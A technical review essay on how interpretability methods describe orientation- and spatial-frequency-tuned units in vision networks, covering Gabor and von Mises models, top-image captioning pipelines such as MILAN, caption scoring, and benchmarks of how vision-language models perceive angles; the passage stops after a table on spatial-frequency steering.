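# Interpreting low-level visual features in neural networks beyond natural-language captions

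## Orientation, spatial frequency and what an explanation must say about them

An image-processing neural network consists of many small elements, called units, each of which turns some part of an image into a single number. Researchers who interpret these networks ask what in an image raises or lowers a unit's number. Neuroscientists ask the same about cells in the visual cortex, and the two fields now borrow each other's methods. A short phrase such as "dog faces" or "wheels" may be enough to describe a unit deep in a network. Units close to the input mostly respond to simpler properties, namely orientation, which is the angle of an edge or stripe, and spatial frequency, which is how fine a pattern is, counted in light-dark cycles per image or per degree of visual angle. Both properties are quantities, but the usual automated explanation is a description in words, which a model writes from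 the images that activate the unit most. It is not obvious how much quantitative information such a description preserves.

### What there is to explain

Suppose a unit responds most strongly to fine stripes tilted at 30 degrees (researchers say it "prefers" them). The natural test pattern is a grating, a set of parallel light and dark stripes. The experimenter chooses its orientation, spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), contrast and phase (where the light bars fall). The grating has to cover the unit's receptive field, which is the only region of the image that affects the unit. Turning the grating step by step and plotting the response against the angle gives an orientation tuning curve. Varying the fineness of the stripes instead gives a spatial frequency tuning curve. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* describes an experiment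 in which monkeys were shown gratings drifting in 36 directions at four spatial frequencies, from 0.5 to 4 cycles per degree.

"Fine stripes at 30 degrees" leaves out most of what a tuning curve contains. It gives the preferred angle but not how quickly the response drops as the grating turns away from it. The word "fine" is worse because it has no fixed meaning, and stripes that are fine for a mouse are very coarse for a monkey. In macaques, a typical cell serving the area just outside the centre of gaze responds best at around 4 cycles per degree. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained networks to predict the activity of mouse visual cells and found that the networks' internal units preferred about 0.08 cycles per degree on average, which fits known values for the mouse.

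A full account would also give the receptive field's position and phase, or state that phase makes no difference. It should cover suppression too, as Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue from macaque recordings in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. Many cells fire at a steady background rate, and particular images push them below it, so describing only the exciting images covers half of the cell's range. The omission matters less for cells with almost no background activity, because there is little to suppress.

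### The Gabor function

For many cells and units at the earliest stage, one equation holds nearly all of this. A Gabor function is a sinusoid under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) envelope. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, uses a form equivalent to

h(x′, y′) = A exp(−x′²/2σx² − y′²/2σy²) cos(2πf x′ + φ)

with coordinates shifted to the centre of the receptive field and rotated:

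x′ = (x − x0) cos θ + (y − y0) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x0) sin θ + (y − y0) cos θ

The function is a map of weights over the image. Where h is positive, extra light raises the response, and where h is negative, extra light lowers it. The cosine produces the alternating stripes and the exponential confines them to a patch. For the unit with the 30-degree stripes, the terms might take these values:

| Term | What it sets | Example unit |
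|---|---|---|
| A | overall strength | any positive value |
| x0, y0 | centre of the patch | middle of the image |
| θ | direction across the stripes | 120° |
| f | spatial frequency | 16 cycles per image |
| φ | phase | 0 (a light bar in the centre) |
| σx, σy | envelope width across and along the stripes | 0.034 of the image width each |

The cosine varies only along x′, so θ is the direction *across* the stripes, and stripes that run at 30 degrees to the horizontal have θ = 120°. If a report gives "30 degrees" without stating the convention, readers could be wrong by 90 degrees, the largest possible error for an orientation.

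If a unit multiplies the image by h and adds up the result, the same parameters also determine how sharp its tuning is. With a round envelope (σx = σy = σ), the response to a grating turned by an angle Δ from the preferred one is very nearly proportional to exp(−4π²σ²f²(1 − cos Δ)). At the table's envelope width of 0.54 stripe cycles, the response falls to half its peak when the grating is turned by 20 degrees. It also falls to half when the grating is about 35% coarser or finer, here at roughly 10 and 22 cycles per image. A wider envelope takes in more stripes and narrows both tuning curves.

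The Gabor function became the standard description of cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, partly because it fitted the data. Working with cats, Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded that it gives a useful and reasonably accurate account of most spatial aspects of "simple" cells, the V1 cells that behave most like the multiply-and-add unit just described. A Gabor-shaped filter also seemed to them an optimal way to sample position and spatial frequency at once. Ringach showed macaques rapid random sequences of gratings and worked out from the spikes which gratings each cell weighted positively and which negatively. After discarding 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes or the fits were unstable, Ringach found that Gabor functions summarised the remaining 70 receptive fields well. Olshausen and Field provided further support in 1996, as *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026)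 recounts, by showing that an algorithm trained only to encode natural images with few active elements arrives at small oriented filters like those of V1.

The fit has limits. Some of the macaque cells had blob-like receptive fields, with broad orientation tuning and a response to any sufficiently coarse pattern, so their "preferred orientation" means little. The sparse-coding theory did not produce such cells, and it predicted more stripes per receptive field than Ringach measured. A single Gabor function also does not describe "complex" cells, which respond to a suitably oriented stripe largely regardless of its phase. It also leaves out suppression from outside the patch, although a grating that extends beyond the patch severely inhibits some V1 cells.

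### The tuning curve and the cost of a vague word

Even where the Gabor function fails, an experimenter can still measure a tuning curve and fit an equation to that. Orientation repeats every 180 degrees, so the usual choice is the von Mises function, the counterpart of a bell curve on a circle. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, apply it to vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, in this form:

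r(θ) = b + A exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θpref) − 1])

Here θ is the orientation of the grating and θpref the preferred one. At θpref the square bracket is zero and the response is b + A. The parameter b is the floor of the curve, A its height above the floor, and κ its sharpness; the 2 inside the cosine makes the curve repeat every 180 degrees. Setting the exponential to one half gives the half-width at half-maximum, the distance from the peak at which the response has lost half its height above the floor:

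half-width = ½ arccos(1 − ln 2/κ)

A solution exists only if κ is at least ½ ln 2, about 0.35. Flatter curves never fall halfway. (Mohan and colleagues place the limit at ln 2, which is stricter than the algebra requires, and assign 90 degrees to anything below it.)

The same curve describes recorded cells well. In *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex*, the fits to individual cells had a median r² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. For drifting gratings, where opposite directions of motion count separately, *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons* uses a more flexible version with a second cosine term, because a cell's two peaks need not lie exactly 180 degrees apart.

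This curve lets us estimate how much response is lost when a word describes orientation imprecisely. A half-width of 20 degrees gives κ = ln 2/(1 − cos 40°) ≈ 2.96. With b = 0, the response is about 42% of its peak at 22.5 degrees from the preferred angle and about 5% at 45 degrees. Everyday English has terms for four orientations: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals. These are 45 degrees apart, so the nearest term can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees, and a grating drawn from it can produce as little as 42% of the response that the right grating would.

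Words work somewhat better for the unit with the 30-degree stripes, since the nearest diagonal is 15 degrees away and yields 67% of the peak. Averaged over all possible preferred angles, the nearest of the four terms yields about 77%. But a reader told only "diagonal" could pick the wrong one, 75 degrees away, where the response is below 1%. Different units can also get the same label. Units that prefer 30 and 60 degrees would both be called "rising diagonal", yet each responds to the other's best grating at only 23% of its peak. Guaranteeing 90% of the peak for every unit of this sharpness would take about twelve orientation terms, one every 15 degrees, so it is simpler to give the angle as a number.

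The 20 degrees used in the worked example is narrower than the tuning of a typical V1 cell. Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, measured 308 cells and found a median half-bandwidth of 23.5 degrees, taken at 71% of the peak response rather than 50%. For a von Mises curve with no floor, that is equivalent to a half-width at half-maximum of about 34 degrees. Such a cell keeps 73% of its peak response at 22.5 degrees, so the four words are less misleading for the median macaque cell than the worked example suggests. Mohan and colleagues treat 15 to 40 degrees as the V1-like range, across which the response at 22.5 degrees runs from 22% to 78% of the peak. A coarse word can therefore be nearly adequate for one unit and badly misleading for its neighbour, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone.

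Ringach and colleagues found cells whose tuning curves had similar widths near the peak but which responded very differently to stripes far from the preferred angle. In the equation, that difference is mostly in b, the floor of the curve. An explanation that gives the peak and half-width should therefore also include the floor, or a score based on the whole curve, such as the orientation selectivity index.

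### Cells, models of cells and learned features

V1 is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes in both mice and monkeys. V4 is an intermediate area of the primate visual cortex whose cells respond to curvature, texture, colour and combinations of these. No equation describes V4 cells as compactly as the Gabor function describes V1 cells, which is a large part of why Lad and colleagues turned to language.

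They started with each cell's top-activating images, the 15 out of 1.2 million photographs to which it responded most strongly. Images this extreme all come from near the top of the tuning curve. These images can show where the peak is, but they contain little information about κ, which measures how fast the response falls away on either side.

Because nobody can show a monkey 1.2 million photographs while recording from its cells, Lad and colleagues used a digital twin, a network trained to predict the responses of particular recorded neurons to any image. The network has a core, shared by all the neurons, that extracts visual features, and a separate readout for each neuron that turns those features into its predicted response. (In the mouse networks of Lima and colleagues, each mouse has its own final readout, which predicts the responses of all its recorded cells.) The standard measure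 of accuracy is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to images held out of training. Lad and colleagues averaged the recorded responses over repeated showings and kept only neurons with a correlation above 0.4, which left 84% of the V1 cells and 52% of the V4 cells. Researchers still have to explain the responses a twin predicts, and Lima and colleagues found that twins with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how their internal units are tuned.

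In an artificial network, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to explain, because one feature can be spread over many neurons and one neuron can take part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: x ≈ zD, where the rows of D are the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each direction can then have its own tuning curve, and Mohan and colleagues measure orientation this way. Some layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 split into parallel branches, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) warns that an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features spread across several. Fel and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a feature need not be a single direction. Orientation is a good example, since angles form a closed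 circle, which does not fit on a line. Their block-sparse featurizer uses small groups of directions as its basic elements.

An "expert-validated" decomposition here breaks a representation into parts that specialists have checked with test stimuli, the network's weights or recordings. The amount of checking varies a good deal between studies. Ringach fitted Gabor functions to the measured receptive fields of living cells and published examples of the remaining error. Mohan and colleagues count a network unit as orientation-selective if its tuning is stronger than in shuffled copies of its own responses at the 5% level, a test that rules out chance but involves no biological cells. Fel and colleagues could directly score recovery of the true parts only on synthetic data they had built from known parts, because nobody knows a real network's true parts in advance.

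## How captions are made from top-activating images

Explaining a unit with a caption usually takes six steps. A researcher chooses a collection of images, ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit, and crops or masks the top-ranked images to the region where the unit is active. A person or a model then describes those regions and condenses the descriptions into one explanation, which the researcher scores. Information about orientation and spatial frequency can be lost at any step. The example here is again the unit that prefers stripes at 30 degrees and 16 cycles per image, with a half-width of 20 degrees.

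### Choosing, ranking and cropping

The collection nearly always consists of photographs, most often from ImageNet, which holds over a million pictures sorted by the object they show. The photographs weren't chosen to cover different orientations, so a given orientation appears only where some object happens to have it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* that explanations improved little once the collection passed about 15,000 images. Large collections are also slow to search. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that one scan of ImageNet takes about 70 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

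Resizing an image changes the spatial frequency of its patterns, measured in cycles per pixel. Stripes at 16 cycles per image are 16 pixels apart in a 256-pixel image, but 56 pixels apart in the 896-pixel images that Google's Gemma 3 model takes. Whether stripes count as "fine" therefore also depends on the size of the copy the describer saw.

Many units produce a value for every position in an image, but a ranking needs one number per image. Ferrando and colleagues average over positions. For a stripe unit, averaging favours photographs that the pattern fills, such as a fence or a striped shirt, over a photograph with one perfectly aligned edge. Taking the maximum favours the aligned edge, and Zhou and colleagues combine the two methods. Contrast also affects the ranking. The example unit gives 84% of its peak response to a grating 10 degrees off its preferred angle, so if its response grows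 in proportion to contrast, 20% more contrast makes up the difference. The top images therefore vary around the preferred angle, and whoever describes them has to estimate the average angle by eye.

Cropping distorts spatial frequency most. The example unit's patch is about a seventh of the image wide and holds roughly two stripe cycles. Image encoders generally enlarge a crop to their input size, so the two cycles fill the frame and look like a couple of broad bars. Masking blanks out everything outside the active region and keeps the scale. But a vision transformer divides the image into square patches, so the mask's outline adds horizontal and vertical edges, which is a problem when the unit responds to edges. Ferrando and colleagues instruct the describing model to ignore the "pixelated effect". A heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the unit is active, avoids both problems but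 leaves the whole scene visible.

### MILAN and the search for an informative description

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, the first method to label individual vision units automatically with free text. They began with people. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 15 top-activating images. A mask on each image marked where the unit's activation exceeded its 99th percentile. The workers summarised the marked regions in one sentence. On these 60,000 sentences the researchers trained two models, one to predict how a person would describe a given set of regions and one to predict how people describe units in general. To label a new unit, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information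 with the unit's regions E:

MILAN(unit) = argmax over d of [log p(d | E) − log p(d)]

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d to describe a unit, whatever its regions. The difference measures how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known.

Subtracting the log prior, log p(d), discourages generic descriptions because they suit many units and so have a high prior. As a hypothetical example, suppose a unit's regions show thin diagonal lines, which people call "lines" 10% of the time and "thin diagonal lines" 2% of the time. Across all units, people use "lines" 5% of the time and "thin diagonal lines" only 0.1%. "Lines" has the higher p(d | E), but after the subtraction it scores log 2, or about 0.7, while "thin diagonal lines" scores log 20, or about 3.0.

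In practice the correction is much weaker. At full strength it also penalised common words such as "the" and produced clumsy sentences, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied log p(d) by 0.2 and only considered 50 candidates that already had a high p(d | E). With this weight, "lines" again scores highest in the invented example. A specific description that people use five times less often for these regions would have to be over 3,000 times rarer across all units to score higher. The weakened correction still slightly improved agreement with the human descriptions on four networks, raising BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, by 0.01 to 0.08 from a base of roughly 0.3.

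People used more adjectives to describe units in early layers than in later ones. In AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, adjectives made up 24% of the words for first-layer units and 10% for fifth-layer units, while nouns rose from 38% to 46%. The change was smaller in the deeper ResNet152, where adjectives fell from 12% to 9%. In a ResNet18 classifier, deleting units that MILAN described with many adjectives reduced accuracy faster than deleting random units.

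Hernandez and colleagues list orientation among the features that researchers had previously found only by hand, and present MILAN as the first automated method able to identify such features at scale. Their published examples support this claim better for the presence of lines than for their angle. In a randomly chosen set, one unit has the human description "horizontal lines" but the MILAN label "Diagonal lines". One example can't establish an error rate, and the study doesn't measure one for orientation.

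The captioning model probably had the information it needed to describe orientation, because it received features from several depths of an image classifier, including the first convolutional layer, where oriented filters are common. The orientation was more likely lost in the human-written descriptions. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each unit and were not asked to give an angle. Their descriptions also did not agree closely, with an average BERTScore between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network.

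### Asking a vision-language model

Current methods replace MILAN's purpose-built captioner with a general vision-language model. In the version Ferrando and colleagues tested, the model receives a feature's top five images, with masks or heat maps, and writes one sentence about what they have in common. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The instructions allow for low-level features but also include the direction to "favor a more general interpretation", which pushes the model from "stripes at 30 degrees" towards "stripes".

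Their own proposal, from March 2026, needs no photographs of the feature. They feed the encoder a plain white image and add the feature's direction w to the activation vector h at every position:

h → h + αw

where α sets the strength. Then they ask the language model what the image shows. They call this steering. It can be combined with the top images by steering the encoder while it processes them. The table gives the probability that an image generated from the explanation activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

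| Encoder and layer | Steering alone | Top images, masks | Top images, heat maps | Combined, masks | Combined, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is the weakest method on this measure, but it clearly conveys some information about the feature, since random directions of the same length scored only 0.44. However, a fluent answer doesn't prove that the feature caused it. With no steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described the blank image as a stylised bird in flight.

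In the Gemma 3 encoder, every method did better in the later layer than in the middle one. Neither layer is early, so the comparison doesn't test edge detectors directly, but the trend suggests that the methods may do worse on them. Ferrando and colleagues report that steering brings out lower-level features, such as repeating patterns and surface textures, but they do not break these down by angle or fineness. Steering also relies on the language model being able to put an angle into words when the encoder represents one, which depends on how well such models perceive orientation.

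Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, published that November, keep the top images and add two kinds of contrast. The simpler is a set of images that barely activate the feature. The other is a pair of reconstructions, one with the feature lowered and one with it raised. To make them, the researchers multiply the feature's activation z by a factor γ in the patches where it is strongest:

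h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

They multiply the feature's activation by a factor, where 0 removes the feature and a value above 1 strengthens it. They then pass the result through the rest of the encoder, and a separately trained decoder turns it back into a picture. Any difference between the two pictures is a candidate for what the feature represents. This method can separate properties that always occur together in the top images. One of their examples distinguishes the presence of a pattern from its density, which is related to spatial frequency.

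GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, tested each explanation by using it to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. With bird photographs and features from the DINOv3 encoder, explanations based on top-activating images alone led to the correct choice 66.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding low-activating images raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions as well raised it to 74.8%. The low-activating images, which were the easier addition, therefore accounted for most of the gain. On ImageNet photographs with the same encoder, adding reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

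A smaller comparison, on 200 of the bird features, bears more directly on captions. The predicting model received the same evidence either as pictures or condensed into one sentence:

| Evidence | As a sentence | As pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and low-activating images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

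With only the top images, using a sentence barely lowers the score. With all three kinds of evidence, it lowers the score by 5.8 points, and adding the reconstructions to the other two no longer helps. Gu and colleagues suggest that one concise sentence can hold only a limited amount of information. Their instructions may contribute, since they list specifics to include, such as colour, texture, shape and body part, but don't mention angle or scale.

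For an orientation unit, a researcher could measure the angle and spacing of the stripes directly in the reconstructions, without words. The study didn't need this measurement, which would only be as accurate as the reconstruction. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. All their patch features came from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and they give no separate results for low-level features.

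### Two problems with the top images

If a unit responds to vertical edges, its top-activating photographs may all show tower blocks, since few things contain so many long, high-contrast vertical edges. The caption "buildings" would then describe the images accurately but explain the unit wrongly. This probably happened with one of MILAN's examples, a unit apparently from AlexNet's second layer that a person described as "picture of white fence beams" and MILAN labelled "Fencing". The same confound complicates brain imaging, where regions selective for a category can also favour the low-level features typical of it.

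Ferrando and colleagues measured a related error, in which the top-image method describes a background feature as an animal. For example, it described a feature for thin branches as a bird perched on a branch. They looked for this error in the 300 features on which steering most outperformed top images at locating the feature. In InternVL3, it occurred for 41.7% of these features with heat maps and 6.3% with masks. These percentages are not typical rates, because the researchers picked features on which the two methods disagreed, but the lower rate with masks shows that hiding the surroundings helps prevent a describer from naming the wrong object.

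Masks can't do the same for the tower blocks. The vertical edges are part of the building, so a mask that keeps the edges also shows windows and walls. Low-activating images of buildings without strong vertical edges would help, as would highly activating images of a picket fence or pine trunk, but ranking images by activation turns these up only by chance.

The other problem is that the top images come from one end of the unit's range. Zhou and colleagues, in May 2026, treated this as a statistical question. Choosing images above a cut-off m amounts to sampling from natural images restricted to s(x) > m, where s(x) is the unit's activation on image x. When high activations are rare, most of the images in such a sample lie only just above the cut-off, and a small change in m can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues instead require only that the *average* activation reach a chosen level,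 and look for the distribution that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to natural images. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly to favour activating ones. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they move smoothly towards the unit's favourites. The researchers draw the samples with an image generator, nudging each picture towards higher activation as it forms.

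Zhou and colleagues arranged sample images by how strongly they activated one feature. At low activation, the images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. At high activation, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. A caption written from the top images would presumably be "tennis ball" and would omit the line markings, which contain the edges and disappear at high activation. Zhou and colleagues present this as a single illustrative case.

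Sampling images across activation levels could in principle recover the width of a tuning curve, which the top images barely constrain. Images that produce half the example unit's peak response should include stripes 20 degrees to either side of the preferred angle. They would also include faint stripes at the preferred angle, because low contrast reduces the response too. Natural-looking images vary in both angle and contrast, so separating the two effects requires patterns whose contrast the experimenter controls.

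Zhou and colleagues also argue that describing a feature in text discards whatever is hard to name. In one trial, they used an existing program, DEXTER, to search for ordinary words that would make an image generator produce pictures that activate a wing-like feature. The best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

### Would the score reveal a 30-degree error?

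If the caption for the example unit were mistakenly "stripes at 60 degrees" instead of 30, stripes at the captioned angle would produce 23% of the unit's peak response, or 57% if the unit were as broadly tuned as the median macaque V1 cell. The score used to evaluate the caption determines whether anyone discovers the mistake.

Some common scores could hardly detect a wrong angle in a caption. One score compares the region where the unit is active with the region that a segmentation model finds when given the caption. The segmentation model would find the same stripes even if the caption gave the wrong angle, unless the model is unusually sensitive to angles. Another score compares the caption with the active regions using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Gu and colleagues found that both scores barely changed across explanations that differed clearly in how well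 they predicted activations.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test the caption on the unit itself. They give it to an image generator, run the resulting pictures through the network, and compare the activations b with the activations a on ordinary control photographs. They use two scores:

AUC = the share of pairs (a, b) in which b is larger

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / standard deviation of a

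The correct caption for an output unit of ResNet18 is the name of its object class. These captions had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.5, compared with 0.47 and −0.1 for random captions.

For the stripe unit, assume that control photographs give 5% of the peak response on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and that the generator draws the stripes exactly as described. The correct caption then has a MAD of 19 and the wrong one a MAD of about 3.6, while the AUC is close to 1 for both. The AUC misses the error because it only measures whether the generated pictures activate the unit more than the control photographs do. The MAD is much lower for the wrong caption, but a researcher who has only that caption has no reason to suspect that another would score 19. "Buildings" could do well on both scores for a vertical-edge unit, since pictures of buildings do activate it. The assumption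 that the generator draws stripes exactly is also generous. Kopf and colleagues checked their generated pictures against photographs of named objects and scenes, which doesn't show whether the generator draws stripes at 60 degrees when asked to.

Kopf and colleagues report that captions are generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones. This agrees with the difference between layers in Gemma 3, but the scoring method could account for part of the gap. Almost every photograph contains edges at many angles, so control images activate an edge detector far more often than they activate a unit for coffee mugs. Even a perfect caption for the edge detector would therefore tend to score lower.

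Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object to earlier human studies because raters saw only the most activating images. A caption can fit those images but fail to describe the ones that activate the unit more weakly, or it can match images that don't activate the unit at all. Their raters mark whether the captioned concept is present in images from the whole range of activations, and the caption's score is the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations. Marking all 50,000 images in their collection would cost about $600 per caption. They reduced this to 72 cents by having two raters mark each of 90 images, chosen mostly because they were likely to affect the correlation, and by correcting for a rater error rate of about 13%.

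Correlating a unit's activations with raters' marks across the whole activation range can clearly expose a caption that names the wrong angle. If gratings appear at all angles in equal numbers, and raters mark a grating as a match when it lies within 15 degrees of the caption's angle, the example unit's activations correlate at 0.87 with the marks for the right caption and at 0.04 with the marks for the wrong one. The correlation should also be lower for "buildings", because raters wouldn't mark fences that activate the unit strongly. The method helps less with photographs. A careful rater would nearly always say that a street scene contains edges at 60 degrees, and marks that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with the activations. Also, the 13% error rate was measured on easy concepts such as "lizard".

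Oikarinen and colleagues applied the score to 200 late-layer units and five captioning methods. A method that fits its description to the full range of activations had the highest average correlation, 0.19. Two methods built on large language models, which work mainly from the top images, scored about 0.12. The researchers attributed the lower scores partly to captions that were too specific to cover weaker activations. They did not test early layers and noted that the ranking could differ there.

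*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests captions as part of producing them. The program crops a unit's top 20 images to their most active regions and groups similar crops, so that a unit with several functions can have several captions. It matches each group to entries from a fixed list of concepts. Then it generates pictures of each concept and counts how many activate the unit above the level that only 1% of real photographs reach. For one unit, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" passed this threshold, compared with 26% for a concept about small round beards, so the second concept was probably wrong.

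The average across units was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that matches images to a word list. The 86% is inflated because the program computes it after discarding the hypotheses that scored below average. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, still a clear improvement over CLIP-Dissect.

The 1% threshold is stricter than CoSy's AUC and more likely to reject the caption "stripes at 60 degrees." If the top 1% of photographs drive the example unit to half its peak, the wrong caption fails because its stripes drive the unit to only 23%. It would pass for the more broadly tuned unit, which reaches 57%. Rejecting the caption doesn't identify the right one, because the program can only try other entries on its list, and a list of 1,200 or 3,000 everyday concepts is unlikely to have an entry for every 15 degrees of orientation.

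The program might discard an edge detector before captioning it. It first drops any unit whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times its median, on the assumption that such a unit has no well-defined function. A unit that finds a suitable edge in most photographs could easily fall below that ratio even if its tuning curve is sharp. Ji and colleagues study only the second-to-last layer in any case, because they argue that colour and texture units near the input contribute little to human understanding of a network.

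## How well vision-language models see orientation and spatial frequency

For a vision-language model to caption an image "stripes at 30 degrees", its image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, has to preserve the angle. The language model then has to turn those vectors into the right words and mention the angle without being asked. If the caption omits the angle, a better prompt can fix that only if the encoder has preserved it.

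A direct question with a known answer tests the encoder and the language model together. To test the encoder separately, researchers keep it fixed and train a linear probe, which predicts the angle from a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. If the probe is accurate but the model's answer is wrong, the error comes from the language model. An inaccurate probe is harder to interpret, because the encoder may represent the angle in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) places probes after the encoder, after the projector (a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's input format) and at the language model's output. It also includes control tasks, on which a trustworthy probe should do badly.

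### Rotated letters and ranked angles

The tumbling-E eye chart, made for patients who can't read Roman letters, shows a capital E facing right, left, up or down. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave such charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat apps. On four charts all 61 letters faced the same way, and on two the directions varied. A seventh chart of normal letters served as a control. Each model ran in a fast mode and a "thinking" mode. The prompt sometimes included a rule for working out the direction from the position of the E's spine. They collected 50,420 judgements. Guessing would score 25%.

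| Model | Accuracy, fast | Accuracy, thinking | Upward chart, fast | Upward chart, thinking | Effect of the rule, fast | Effect of the rule, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% | +0.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% | −8.3 | −9.4 |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% | +24.9 | +3.8 |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | −7.6 | −12.9 |

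Thinking mode helped Grok and Gemini a lot, barely changed Claude and slightly hurt GPT. The rule's effect was even less predictable. It lowered Claude's accuracy in the app, but through the API, the interface that programs use, Claude scored 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it. The cause of this difference is unknown because the API figures come from an earlier run, the apps process images in their own way, and the researchers didn't always log the exact model version. Captioning pipelines normally use the API, so accuracy figures from a chat app may not apply to them.

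In fast mode, most of Claude's mistakes came from the upward chart, where it misread every E, mostly as facing down. It read the downward chart perfectly. An upward E becomes a downward one after either a half-turn or a top-to-bottom flip, so these mistakes don't reveal which of the two the model confuses. Wasif and colleagues favour the flip, or mirror-image, explanation. Confusing half-turns would be harmless for stripes, which look the same after a half-turn, but confusing flips could be serious. A flip turns stripes at 30 degrees into stripes at 150 degrees, and the example unit of the earlier sections (30 degrees, 16 cycles per image, half-width 20 degrees) would respond to those at about 1% of its peak.

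Gemini's errors were certainly not all half-turns. In fast mode it got 11% of the leftward chart right and almost none of the upward and downward ones, and 59% of its errors were the answer "right". The leftward letters can hardly account for so many, so Gemini must also have labelled some upward or downward letters "right", an error of 90 degrees. Its answers were still consistent, with every letter given the same label on 96% of the single-direction charts. Asking a model again and checking that the answers agree would therefore not have exposed the problem.

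Four directions 90 degrees apart are a coarse test, because describing sharply tuned units takes steps of about 15 degrees. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (October 2026) includes a finer test, in which models rank several angles by how wide they are. Claude Opus 4.7 put 88.5% of pairs in the right order, GPT-5.4-mini 80.1%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 76.4%, InternVL3.5-38B 69.2% and Qwen3-VL-30B 59.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. All five models ranked sizes much better, at 91.1% to 96.8%. Part of the difficulty with angles is specific to this task, because the models sometimes read the wrong side of an angle, which can't happen with a set of stripes.

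Older models had a similar weakness. In late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 51 vision tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. Relative to healthy adults, they did worse on low-level tests, such as comparing the tilt or length of lines, than on high-level tests, such as naming objects (mean difference 0.39 in relative performance, p = .003). Each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 16 to 18 tests. Those models are long out of date, and GPT's and Grok's best eye-chart scores suggest that some models can now read a clearly drawn direction easily. But *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) still reports consistent failures in a test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

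### Low and high spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is harder to test with a direct question, since "fine" has no fixed meaning. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) avoided the word by combining the low frequencies from a photo of one object, such as a shark, with the high frequencies from a photo of another, such as a clock. They then asked the model which of 16 objects best described the picture. The answer shows which frequencies the model relied on.

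They then tried to direct the models to one band or the other. One method used a prompt that GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote and refined over several rounds. In the other, they fed 32 learned vectors, called steering tokens, into the encoder alongside the picture without changing the model's weights. This method is different from Ferrando and colleagues' steering. The table gives the share of answers that named the object in the targeted band.

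| | Low, neutral prompt | Low, targeted prompt | Low, steering tokens | High, neutral prompt | High, targeted prompt | High, steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1% | 57.1% | – | 57.9% | 65.3% | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | – | 55.9% | 66.7% | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 98.8% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
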